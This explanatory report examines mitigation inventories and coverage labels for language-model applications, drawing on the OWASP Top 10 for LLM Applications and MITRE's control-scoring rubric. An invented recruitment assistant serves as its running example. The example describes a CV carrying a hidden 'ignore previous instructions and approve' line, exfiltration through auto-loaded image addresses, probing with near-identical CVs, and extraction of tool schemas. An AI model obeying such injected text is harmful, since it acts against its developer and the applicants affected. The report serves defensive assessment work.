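# Mitigation inventories and coverage labels for language-model applications: what assurance they give

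## Risk catalogues, control inventories and coverage labels

A control inventory is a list of the measures that an organisation says it has against a set of risks. Security teams now keep such lists for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They usually arrange the list by a risk catalogue, a published, numbered list of risks or attack techniques, and grade each row with a coverage label such as "partial", "strong" or "gap".

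The measures themselves are called controls, or mitigations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, defines controls in its glossary to include policies, procedures and organisational structures as well as technical means. A rule that a manager must approve every payment is a control, and so is software that scans incoming email.

How much a reader can learn from a coverage label depends on what the team had to show before assigning it. Teams differ a good deal on that, even though the label looks like a measurement.

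### The parts of a language-model application

In an invented example, applicants send in CVs and a recruiter asks an assistant which applicants suit a vacancy. The assistant uses a language model, a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which here are to score each CV against the requirements of the post and to keep salaries confidential. The application then adds the recruiter's question and the retrieved documents, in this case the CVs. From this text, the model produces an output, which may be an answer for the recruiter or a request to use a tool. A tool is a function the developer has connected to the model, such as searching the applicant database or sending an interview invitation. An application is an agent when the model's output selects the tools and triggers their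 use, often over several steps.

The system prompt, the question and the CVs all reach the model as one stretch of text, and an applicant can exploit that. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) describes a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The hidden line is a prompt injection, which is text that reaches a model and makes it act against the intentions of the application's developer or user. This injection is indirect because the candidate has no access to the system and relies on the application to pick up the text. A user who types such an instruction into the chat is attempting a direct injection.

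Databases have a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a command. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never executes the data. David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix, because a model has no separate category for instructions and predicts the next token from all the text so far. He therefore advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to be wary of any product whose vendor claims to "stop" them.

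A guardrail is a filter or classifier that inspects a model's inputs, outputs or tool calls to reduce the likelihood of harm. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview*, part of the documentation for its Foundry platform for building AI applications, uses the word for a named collection of such checks. For each check, the developer specifies a risk, where to look for it, and how to respond. Foundry can look for risks at four points: the user's input, an agent's proposed tool call, the content the tool returns, and the final output.

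How an application responds to a detected attack matters as much as the detection. Foundry checks documents for hidden instructions using a Microsoft feature called Prompt Shields, which returns two values for each request, "detected" and "filtered". If "detected" is true and "filtered" is false, the classifier flagged the CV but the application still passed it to the model. Detection only leaves a record unless it is combined with enforcement, which means blocking or changing an action. David C points out that an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right, so a log of failed tool calls may still help expose the attempt early.

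Containment reduces the impact of an injection by limiting what a misled model can reach or do. David C writes that, in the worst case, an injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the application's tools. He wants developers to rely more on deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary program code that constrains the system's actions whatever the model produces. He cites a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes that party's text. An applicant has no right to send interview invitations, so the assistant should have no access to the invitation tool while it processes a CV. This protection holds even if every filter misses the hidden line.

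### Building the inventory, one row at a time

Teams build an inventory in much the same order whatever the system. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Methodology Overview* gives the steps for technology platforms: identify the platform's security controls, review each one, find the attack techniques it can mitigate, score its effectiveness, and write the mapping. The centre is part of MITRE, an American non-profit, and takes the techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. The centre's reviewers work from the available product documentation. A team defending its own application also has to fix the scope at the start and name an owner and some evidence at the end.

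For the recruitment assistant, the team picks the *Top 10 for LLM Applications* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition in August, with prompt injection as the first entry. The choice of catalogue limits what the inventory can show, because a risk outside the catalogue gets no row. None of the ten categories listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* is about unfair treatment of applicants, a serious omission for a recruitment tool. To include that risk, the team would need a second catalogue or a row of its own.

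The next step is to define the scope by recording the application, its version, and its users, data and tools, which determine which risks apply. Microsoft's *Guided set up* automates this step for agents in Foundry. The developer answers a few questions about the agent's intended users, data handling and tool use, and the software matches the answers to risk categories and applies controls at the relevant points. The recruitment team records that the inventory covers the live version of the assistant, with its database search and invitation tool.

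The team then lists its controls. It can select and adapt them from SP 800-53, NIST's large general catalogue of security and privacy controls. NIST also plans overlays for AI systems, which are adapted selections from that catalogue, but in August 2026 it still described them as work to come. The recruitment team lists three controls against prompt injection: the Prompt Shields check on documents, a rule that a recruiter must confirm each invitation, and a log of all tool calls. Each control gets its own row, and the first is the example for the rest of the procedure.

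A mapping, or crosswalk, links a control to a risk. In the NIST report *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) complain that many existing mappings record that two items are related but not how. The reader cannot tell whether the items are equivalent, whether one helps to achieve the other, or whether they merely overlap. Scarfone and colleagues ask mappers to document their assumptions beforehand, including who will use the mapping, for what purpose, and how exhaustive it will be. They also recommend recording only the strongest direct links, because a table that includes every tenuous link loses its value.

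They offer several vocabularies for describing the link. In one, item A "supports" item B when applying A, alone or with other things, achieves B in whole or in part. The mapper can add that A is one example of a way to achieve B, an integral part of B, or a prerequisite for it. Nobody wants to achieve a risk, so the recruitment team first has to restate the risk as a goal, which is that instructions hidden in a CV do not steer the assistant. The document check partly supports that goal and is one example of a way to pursue it.

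Published mappings can be much harder to interpret. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) covers OWASP's separate list for web applications. One row links the risk "Broken Access Control" to the control "Continuous Monitoring" with the words "functional" and "intersects with" and the number 3. The words come from a scheme by Scarfone and colleagues, in which a "functional" mapping compares the results of carrying out two items, and "intersects with" means that each item has some content the other lacks. These terms suit two similar lists, such as two versions of one standard. Applied to a risk and a control, they show little more than that monitoring has some bearing on broken access control, and they don't show whether monitoring would keep an intruder out.

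Grading the link is the step with the most room for judgement. Suppose the team writes "partial". It may mean that the check catches some hidden instructions and misses others. It may equally mean that the check covers CVs and leaves the recruiter's typing unexamined, or that it detects without blocking, or just that the team was unsure and took the middle word. Only a written rule for each label lets an outsider tell these apart. Finally the team names a person who answers for the control and files its evidence. The finished row looks like this:

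| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Prompt injection (OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026) |
| Scope | Recruitment assistant, live version, with database search and invitation tool |
| Control | Prompt Shields check for document attacks, set to block |
| Link | Supports, in part: instructions hidden in a CV do not steer the assistant |
| Coverage label | Partial |
| Owner | Lead developer of the assistant |
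| Evidence | Microsoft's product documentation; export of the guardrail settings |

### Four claims that a row may make

A customer who sees this row could take it to mean any of four things, each needing its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the control exists. Microsoft's documentation shows that Foundry has a check for document attacks. The same documentation would support this claim for every other Foundry customer, including those who have never looked at their settings.

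The second claim is that the control is switched on for this application and at the right point. In Foundry, Prompt Shields has an additional defence named Spotlighting, which re-encodes documents to mark them as less trusted than the user's prompt, but it is off by default. Microsoft's overview also lists Spotlighting among the risks and features that Foundry does not yet support for agents. A developer can add it to a guardrail and assign the guardrail to an agent, but it will have no effect there. The basic document check can also be lost, because an agent's guardrail fully overrides that of the underlying model. If the team configures the check on the model and then gives the agent a custom guardrail without it, the check no longer applies. The recruitment assistant fetches CVs through its database search, so the check has to run on the content that the tool returns, not only on the user's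 input. A reviewer can verify most of this by comparing the exported settings in the evidence field with the documentation.

Neither document supports the claim that the control works in tests. To support it, someone has to run CVs with hidden instructions through the assistant, count how many of the attacks succeed, and report what kinds they tried. The kinds of attack matter because David C warns that attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, so a filter that blocks a familiar phrase may not block a paraphrase. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* makes similar distinctions for security controls in general. Its assessment step is meant to check whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome", and a control can be implemented correctly and operate as intended without producing the desired outcome.

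The strongest claim is that the remaining risk is acceptable. NIST's glossary defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk left after security measures have been applied. Estimating it requires both the likelihood and the size of the harm. Evidence can inform the decision to accept that risk but does not settle it. The same document check, with the same test results, might be enough for a firm whose recruiters look at every CV themselves but inadequate for one whose assistant rejects candidates unaided. David C writes that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. The remaining risk can also be acceptable where the weaker claims fail. For example, an assistant that only suggests interview questions, and has no tools or confidential data, could be labelled "gap" for prompt injection and still pose a risk that its owner is right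 to accept.

Evidence supplies assurance, which one definition in NIST's glossary entry *Security Assurance* describes as whatever justifies a person's confidence in a claim about security or privacy. Assurance therefore always applies to a particular claim. An export of settings may give a great deal of assurance that a control is switched on but none that it works in tests. A team's evidence standard is the minimum it requires before it awards a label. Two teams with identical software can honestly award "strong" and "partial" because one asks for a feature and the other for a test result.

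### What inventories are for

Most people who use inventories want something more modest than proof of security, such as a way to find gaps. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities of generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks, and OWASP suggests that organisations use it to see which controls address which risks and where coverage is missing. An inventory is good for finding gaps even if its evidence standard is low, because a team that cannot name a single control against a risk knows it has a gap without running a test. A listed control is much weaker evidence that a risk is covered, since the control may be switched off.

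Another purpose is to give people a shared vocabulary. Developers, lawyers and purchasing staff need to mean the same thing by "prompt injection" to discuss it, and NIST (2025) lists a common language as an aim of its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The owner field makes the list a work plan by assigning each "gap" or "partial" to somebody, and the next reviewer can check whether that person did the work.

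Sellers also use inventories to answer customers' questions. A company that buys software wants to know how the seller protects its data, and a prepared list saves the seller from writing a new reply each time. Formal audits and certificates are available for buyers who want an outside assessment, but many accept the seller's own list, which is a self-assessment. Slavic401k's *Information Assurance*, a page on the public trust centre of an American retirement plan provider, is typical of such lists, with entries that begin "Mechanisms exist to". According to one entry, mechanisms exist to assess whether the company's controls operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. This is a claim of the first kind, that a mechanism exists, about evidence of the third kind, the results of testing. A customer who wanted those results would still have to ask for them.

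## The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications as the list being mapped

The recruitment team took the risks in its inventory from OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, so what each label means depends on what OWASP includes under that risk. The current edition, dated 3 August 2026, is the third major version. It has 122 pages, up from 46, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security-testing company Citadelo. The table lists the ten risks in order, with short descriptions based on those of Respan (2026), which sells security tests for agents.

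| Code | Risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 | Prompt Injection | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend |
| LLM02:2026 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data reaches an unauthorised channel, such as an answer, a log or a tool call |
| LLM03:2026 | Excessive Agency | The application has more power than its task requires, so bad output can lead to damaging actions |
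| LLM04:2026 | Supply Chain | Someone has tampered with a third-party model, dataset or other component |
| LLM05:2026 | Data and Model Poisoning | An attacker corrupts data that the model learns from or retrieves |
| LLM06:2026 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, slows the service or lets an attacker clone the model |
| LLM07:2026 | Misinformation | People or software act on output that is wrong but credible |
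| LLM08:2026 | Hidden Context Exposure | Users extract instructions or background text meant only for the model |
| LLM09:2026 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Attackers exploit the similarity search that selects text for the model |
| LLM10:2026 | Improper Output Handling | Another program uses the model's output without checking it first |

The list treats the model as one component of an application. OWASP has a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions, and it advises teams to read both. The recruitment assistant can send invitations, so its team would need rows from both lists.

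### How OWASP ranked the risks

Earlier editions relied entirely on the judgement of people who build, attack and defend these systems. For the 2026 edition, the project also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told the software-security company ReversingLabs that his team built classifiers to sort the records and that 6,639 of them had enough detail. This excluded 1,075 records, about 14 per cent, which may differ from the rest.

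Practitioners' votes made up about 75 per cent of the final ranking and incident data about 25 per cent. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because they regard the list as a consensus product and did not want one noisy year of data to overturn it. The incident data could still move a risk when the two sources differed widely. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, and it finished seventh, two places higher than in 2025. Both sources supported a higher place for excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third.

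Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs also interviewed, points out that the two sources measure different things. The vote reflects what practitioners worry about and work on, and the incident data reflect harm that has already happened. Combining them gives a reasonable reading list for a security team, but a risk's place on the list doesn't show how often it occurs or how much damage to expect from it.

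### Why prompt injection comes first

Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect". In a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP argues that teams work hard to defend against injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database and the count understates the risk.

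The weights alone may not explain why prompt injection ranked first. If the project averaged each risk's places in the two rankings, prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, would score at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Votes and incidents agreed on sensitive information disclosure, and if both placed it second, it would score 2 and take first place. The project may have combined vote totals instead of places, in which case a wide lead in the vote could have kept prompt injection first. Otherwise, the argument about defences must also have affected the ranking. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from another security company, calls that argument the main reason prompt injection stayed first.

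A low incident count could mean that mitigations work, because a blocked injection usually leaves nothing to report. But the count would be just as low if attackers seldom tried, or if they succeeded and nobody recorded it. Incident counts leave out failed attempts, so they can't distinguish between these cases.

Successful injections could easily go unrecorded. Vulnerability databases mostly collect flaws in products with many customers, who need to know about a flaw to install the fix. If a hidden line in a CV makes a firm's in-house assistant inflate the applicant's score, the firm has little reason to publish that. It may not find out, because the applicant looks much like any other good applicant.

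An analyst may also classify a known injection by its result. If injected text makes an assistant email out salary data, the incident could count as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency. Respan describes excessive agency as applying regardless of what caused the model to misbehave, so some incidents in that category may well have started with an injection.

The 2026 edition is the first with incident data, so there is no earlier count to support Citadelo's claim that exploitation in production is becoming rarer. The low count also cannot support Invicti's conclusion that the defences are working. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If he is right, any effect the defences have must come mainly from measures outside the model.

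If OWASP is right that defences keep the count down, firms with weak defences should suffer many more injections than firms with strong ones, given similar numbers of attempts. Figures comparing these firms would be much better evidence than the low total.

The same databases may capture misinformation incidents better, because a customer who receives a wrong answer can often see the mistake and complain. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security company Mend.io, claims that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. A count of incidents can show that such failures are common but not what they cost.

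The recruitment team still needs a row on prompt injection. Its assistant reads documents from strangers who want something from the team, which is a better reason to prioritize prompt injection than its first place on a general list.

### Checking the list against documented attacks

Another way to test a catalogue is to check whether its categories describe known attacks. Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) did this with OWASP's categories in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, published in the proceedings of AMCIS 2026, an information systems conference. They used directed content analysis, looking for the categories in each of 52 case studies from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems.

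They found "substantial but uneven alignment" between the two frameworks, with three kinds of gap. Some OWASP categories are underrepresented in ATLAS, perhaps because attackers seldom exploit those weaknesses. But the case studies, like the incident databases, include only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up. There were also gaps around vulnerabilities specific to one kind of data, such as text, images or sound, and the OWASP list does not cover what attackers do to prepare.

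The gap around attackers' preparation matters most for an inventory. An attacker might send the recruitment assistant a dozen near-identical CVs to learn which words raise the score. Monitoring that spots the pattern could expose the attacker before the real attempt, but it doesn't clearly belong under any of the ten risks. A team that works down the OWASP list might never think of it. A team that already has it would probably file it under prompt injection, where it would add to the list of controls without blocking any injected instructions.

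The study predates the August edition, which puts more emphasis on instructions hidden in images and audio. The study's findings on modality may therefore fit the new list less well.

### How an old label loses its meaning

OWASP assigns its codes by rank, so an entry's code changes whenever its rank does. The revision history in OWASP (2024) dates version 1.0 to 1 August 2023, version 1.1 to 16 October 2023 and the 2025 edition to 18 November 2024. The next table shows what each code has meant, using version 1.1 for 2023.

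| Code | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure Output Handling | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
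| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

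Only LLM01 has kept its name in every version of the list. Suppose a supplier answers "LLM06: covered" on a security questionnaire. In 2023 the supplier could have meant that a filter removes personal data from the model's answers. In 2025 the same answer would have been about an agent's tools and permissions, and a customer who looks up the code today will expect something like a spending cap. Even if the 2023 answer was true and the filter may still be running, that customer will believe the supplier claimed a protection it never mentioned.

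Writing the year into the code prevents this misreading. FINOS's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, part of an AI governance framework for the finance industry, uses the form "LLM07:2025". A year given separately is less reliable because people name the editions differently. HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025* calls the older list "2024", but OWASP published its 2025 edition in November 2024, so a row marked "OWASP 2024" could refer to either edition.

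Old codes stay in use for a long time. A guide from the security company CrowdStrike still explains version 1.1. Bugcrowd, which recruits outside hackers to find security flaws, presents the 2025 codes as the current list. Further down the same page, it says that OWASP has published a 2026 edition and that Bugcrowd is reviewing it.

A conversion table makes it easy to renumber the rows, but some risks have no single successor. OWASP dropped Insecure Plugin Design as a separate entry in 2025, and Respan traces its content to both Excessive Agency and Supply Chain. Published conversions also disagree about the former Model Theft entry, which Respan places under Unbounded Consumption and Bugcrowd places under Sensitive Information Disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine lists model cloning among the effects of unbounded consumption, which favours Respan's version.

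A risk's scope can also widen while its name stays the same. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth place to tenth, but it now includes terminals that act on control codes in the model's output and chat windows that automatically load outside content. A team that labeled this risk "covered" in 2025 because it had made its web page safe would have to check both before using the label again.

Invicti reports that the new edition of the OWASP list replaces the links in each entry with a single appendix, which maps all ten risks to nine other frameworks and specifies the version of each. Recording the versions lets a reader work out what an old mapping meant, but somebody still has to decide whether it holds for the new edition.

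### From System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure

The label for System Prompt Leakage is probably the hardest to carry over. The 2025 entry covered the system prompt, while its replacement, Hidden Context Exposure, also covers other material that the application gives the model but does not intend users to see. SC Media lists developer instructions, policy information and tool schemas (descriptions of the tools and the inputs they accept).

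Suppose the recruitment team marked System Prompt Leakage "covered" in 2025 because a filter blocked any answer that repeated the system prompt. A recruiter asks what the assistant can do, and it replies with the name of the invitation tool and the fields the tool accepts. The filter finds no match and lets the answer through. The label was defensible for that filter in 2025. Under the 2026 heading, the filter addresses only part of the hidden context, so the team could honestly write "partial" at most, even though the software is the same.

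In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, Meiri (2026) draws on research by the internet-security company Akamai into more than 170 real AI assistants. He reports that an assistant may refuse a direct request for sensitive data and still reveal its tools, limits or sources of knowledge. These details help an attacker write an injection for a particular tool. Akamai is about to sell a detector for this kind of probing, so it has an interest in the finding.

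The new entry also changes which controls deserve credit. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover the hidden context, to keep passwords and other secrets out of it, and never to rely on it alone to control access. The filter then matters less than reviewing everything in the context and the harm that disclosing it could do. Invicti reports that OWASP's severity scale for this risk runs from informational to critical, depending on what the leak makes possible.

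The recruitment team's system prompt tells the model to keep salaries confidential. That instruction is a weak control because the model still has access to the salaries. It would be safer for the database to withhold salary records from any user not authorized to see them. A team that built its application this way in 2025 could keep a good label under the new heading, and would have better evidence for it than a filter's settings.

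### Mitigations for a model that will be fooled

OWASP has become more pessimistic about preventing prompt injection. In *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, OWASP wrote that "it is unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention" and listed measures that could reduce the impact. In 2026, OWASP begins its advice on prevention by stating that no reliable mechanism exists today, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from the security-training company HackerDNA.

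The project leaders now tell developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". They want a system in which nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection had once seemed as avoidable as SQL injection but had turned out not to be. In the OWASP (2026) announcement, he calls for "enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do".

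For prompt injection, the main mitigation is to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. OWASP also recommends checking an agent before deployment for Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the dangerous combination of being able to read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. HackerDNA says that removing any one of these abilities blocks the most serious attacks.

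The recruitment assistant has all three, through its applicant database, the CVs and the invitation tool. It needs the CVs and applicant data to do its job, so the team would have to look at outside communication. It could remove the invitation tool and let recruiters send invitations themselves, but a route might remain. If the chat window automatically loads images from web addresses in the model's answers, an injected instruction can make the model write private data into such an address. The browser then sends that data to the attacker's server when it requests the image. The team would miss this if it assessed prompt injection and improper output handling as two unrelated rows.

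OWASP gives three causes of excessive agency: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Citadelo illustrates them with a tool that summarises email. The tool only needs to read messages, using the permissions of the person who asked. If it can also send messages, an injection can make it do so. If it runs outside that person's account, the message may go out in anybody's name. If sending doesn't require confirmation, there is no chance to stop the message.

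The recommended mitigations address these causes. Developers should give an agent few tools, restrict what each tool does, and run the agent with the requesting user's permissions. They should also avoid open-ended tools, such as one that executes any command, and require a person to approve high-impact actions. Respan adds that ordinary program code should check each privileged call again just before it runs.

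These measures differ in how easily an outsider can verify them. A reviewer can check an account's permissions to see whether the assistant can delete a record. Human approval is harder to judge because it works only if the recruiter reads the invitation before clicking "confirm".

Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP arranges its mitigations for sensitive information disclosure in tiers so that teams can introduce them gradually. An inventory should record which tier the team has reached, because the entry "OWASP mitigations in place" could describe a team that has just started or one that has finished.

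If no control reliably prevents injection, "covered" in the LLM01 row cannot mean that injections will fail. The recruitment team would do better to replace its single "partial" with two grades, one for how far its document filter reduces the number of successful injections and one for how far its permissions limit the damage from those that still succeed.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he agrees in principle with the advice on containment but fears that security teams will respond by adding more gates and approval steps. He argues that nobody can inspect and approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh on every run. He would put the effort into detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt.

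His objection is strongest against approval steps that depend on predicting what an agent will do, and weaker against permissions. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, says in the same article that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not. If the recruitment assistant's account can read only the CVs for one vacancy, no injection can make it fetch the others through that account, and the team does not have to predict what the injection will contain.

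Permissions do much less against misinformation. The recruitment assistant could give a qualified applicant a low score without exceeding its permissions. Citadelo reports that, for this risk, OWASP recommends a "Claim-Check-Act" pattern, which puts a check between producing a claim and acting on it. Here, a recruiter would compare the score with the CV before rejecting anyone.

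## MITRE's scoring rubric: minimal, partial and significant

A team that takes its risks from OWASP still needs a rule for choosing between "partial" and "strong". MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense wrote such a rule for mainstream security products. Its assessors grade products as "minimal", "partial" or "significant" against the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

ATT&CK sorts attackers' methods by purpose. A tactic is a goal at some stage of an attack, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and a technique is a way to achieve it. Many techniques have narrower sub-techniques, such as malicious attachments and malicious links under phishing. Entries also list procedure examples, recorded cases of attackers using the technique.

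The centre began with Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to Microsoft's *MITRE ATT&CK® mappings released for built-in Azure security controls* (2021), little data existed on how a platform's built-in controls mitigate particular techniques. The centre has since applied the same rubric to Amazon's and Google's clouds, Intel's vPro hardware and the Microsoft 365 office suite. Its Microsoft 365 mapping links 38 product features to ATT&CK in about 800 rows.

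The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Security Stack Mappings* describes the Microsoft 365 results as "independent assessments". They are more independent than a seller's own table, but Microsoft contributed to the list of Azure controls, and the Center's *2025 Impact Report* names Microsoft as a founding partner in a member-funded programme.

### Three scores for each technique

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Scoring Rubric* allows an assessor to give a control up to three scores against the same technique. "Protect" is for preventing the technique or minimising its impact, "detect" is for noticing it, and "respond" is for dealing with an attack that has succeeded. A control that only writes a log can therefore score for detection without scoring for protection.

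The assessor considers three main factors. Coverage is how much of the behaviour in ATT&CK's description the control addresses. The assessor uses the procedure examples to check this against real attacks. The temporal factor is how often the control operates, which may be continuously, once a day or only after another event. Accuracy applies to detection and concerns false alarms and missed attacks. The table gives the conditions for each grade.

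| Grade | Protect | Detect | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Low coverage, whatever the other factors | Low or uncertain coverage, whatever the other factors | Gives an analyst extra information about the attack |
| Partial | Medium to high coverage; operates within hours or days | Medium to high coverage; operates within hours or days; unknown or suboptimal accuracy or timing | Stops the attack from spreading, for example by quarantining a file or disabling an account |
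| Significant | High coverage; operates in real time or within minutes | High coverage; few false alarms or missed attacks; operates in real time or within minutes | Removes the threat, for example by deleting malware |

The rubric sets no numerical thresholds for low, medium and high coverage. It also has no score that exactly fits a control that protects in real time with medium coverage. Such a control's coverage is too low for "significant", but it acts faster than the timing condition for "partial" describes. Most assessors would presumably choose "partial".

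"Partial" is especially hard to interpret for detection because it can describe either a control that someone has measured and found mediocre or one whose accuracy nobody knows. The recruitment team's "partial" had the same ambiguity, and MITRE's published rubric does not resolve it.

A grade may be based on product documentation that gives little detail about what a feature does in practice. One row in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *M365 Microsoft 365 Defender Capability Group* covers the theft of NTDS, the database of accounts on a Windows network. The assessor graded Microsoft Defender for Identity "minimal" because the documentation for one of its alerts "implies that it may be able to detect" the transfer of that file. Readers can see how thin the evidence is from the assessor's comment, but not from the grade alone.

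### From sub-techniques to one grade

A technique's grade has to reflect the grades of its sub-techniques. If a control gives significant protection against most of them and against the procedure examples, the assessor grades the whole technique "significant". If it gives significant protection against only a minority of the sub-techniques, the assessor must lower the overall grade, however well the control handles the procedure examples. How far to lower it is "left to the discretion of the assessor".

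Defender for Identity, for example, has significant or partial detection for a few sub-techniques of OS Credential Dumping (copying passwords and other login data from an operating system). It has none for the rest, so the assessor graded it "minimal" for the whole technique.

Assessors leave some sub-techniques out of the calculation because they concern an operating system that the platform does not support. The rubric also advises assessors to omit a sub-technique if a control could technically mitigate it but nobody would use the control for that purpose. A missing row therefore doesn't prove that the control has no effect on that sub-technique.

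Suppose the recruitment firm buys an email scanner. Before delivery, the scanner opens each attachment in an isolated virtual computer and withholds any file that behaves maliciously. It checks attachments again after delivery and quarantines any that it can now identify as malicious. It does not inspect links. The seller publishes no figures for false alarms or missed attacks.

For malicious attachments, the documentation supports high coverage within seconds, so the scanner is rated "significant" for protection. Detection is rated "partial" because its accuracy is unknown. Response is also "partial" because quarantine stops a file from spreading but doesn't remove it. If the scanner ran only once a night, protection would fall to "partial" even if it caught the same files, because a recruiter might open a malicious file before the scan.

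ATT&CK version 16.1 lists four sub-techniques of phishing: attachments, links, third-party services such as social media, and phone calls. The scanner addresses one of the four.

| Score | Malicious attachments | Phishing as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Significant | Minimal |
| Detect | Partial | Minimal |
| Respond | Partial | Minimal |

The seller could honestly advertise "significant" protection against malicious attachments, while a customer who looked up phishing as a whole would find "minimal". If an update added equally good protection against malicious links, the scanner would cover two of the four phishing sub-techniques. The rubric has no rule for exactly half, so two careful assessors could reach different grades.

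Published grades can be difficult to reconstruct too. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense grades Safe Attachments, a Microsoft feature that scans files, "significant" for responding to phishing as a whole. A comment in the same mapping says the feature quarantines suspicious files or blocks access to them, but the rubric lists quarantine under "partial". The assessor may have had another function in mind. In a comment in an older version of the mapping, the Center credits multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, with "significant/partial/minimal" protection against phishing, without choosing one of the three grades.

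### Configuration, alternative routes and age

The grades describe what a product can do, which a customer may not have enabled. Safe Attachments, for example, requires particular licences. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365*, a document from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, requires administrators to add all users to one of two preset protection policies. Any accounts an administrator forgets to add may lack the protection that earned the grade.

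Someone can also turn the protection off later, and the product's published grade would not change. Elastic's *Microsoft 365 Exchange Safe Attachment Rule Disabled* describes an alert for this event, which could be the work of an attacker or an insider.

The choice of controls also limits the result. For Azure, the centre mapped controls that function independently and left out features that customers enable as part of another product. According to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, third-party products were out of scope, and the centre encouraged companies to map their own products with the same method. Because a seller can use MITRE's rubric without MITRE's involvement, readers need to know who did the grading.

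Attackers can respond to a control by switching to a sub-technique it does not cover, such as sending a link when the email scanner blocks attachments. If switching takes no extra effort, even "significant" protection against attachments may hardly reduce the number of successful attacks. The overall grade can also be too low. If the firm's recruiters receive files from strangers but never open links or take calls from them, attachments account for most of their exposure to phishing, and "minimal" understates the scanner's value to that firm.

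Grades also go out of date. Bergeron (2024) explains in *The Best Defense is a Security Capability Mapped to ATT&CK* that MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year while the product mappings fall behind. MITRE had added 107 techniques and modified 480 since version 9, which the original Amazon mapping used. The centre therefore committed to regular updates. According to the Infosec Institute, Jon Baker, then the centre's research director, had already warned that such mappings were "often error prone and difficult to maintain".

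### What MITRE says the mappings are for

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense explains in *Mappings Use Cases* that "coverage" of a set of techniques "does not mean complete protection", only some mitigation. It expects engineers to use its mappings to choose controls and find gaps, and incident responders to use them to describe an attack in shared terms. It also writes that a mapping conveys "at least partial protection", detection or response. "Partial" apparently has its everyday meaning there, because the Center's rubric has a lower grade, "minimal".

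The centre also lists identifying residual risks among the uses. A mapping can help by showing which techniques a firm has no control against. But the rubric does not account for how often attackers will try a technique against the firm or how much harm they would do, so its grades cannot show how large the remaining risk is.

Some of the centre's other mappings have no grades. In the *Mapping Methodology* for NIST's SP 800-53, a control is either mapped to a technique or not. This avoids implying more precision than the evidence supports, but it doesn't distinguish weak controls from strong ones.

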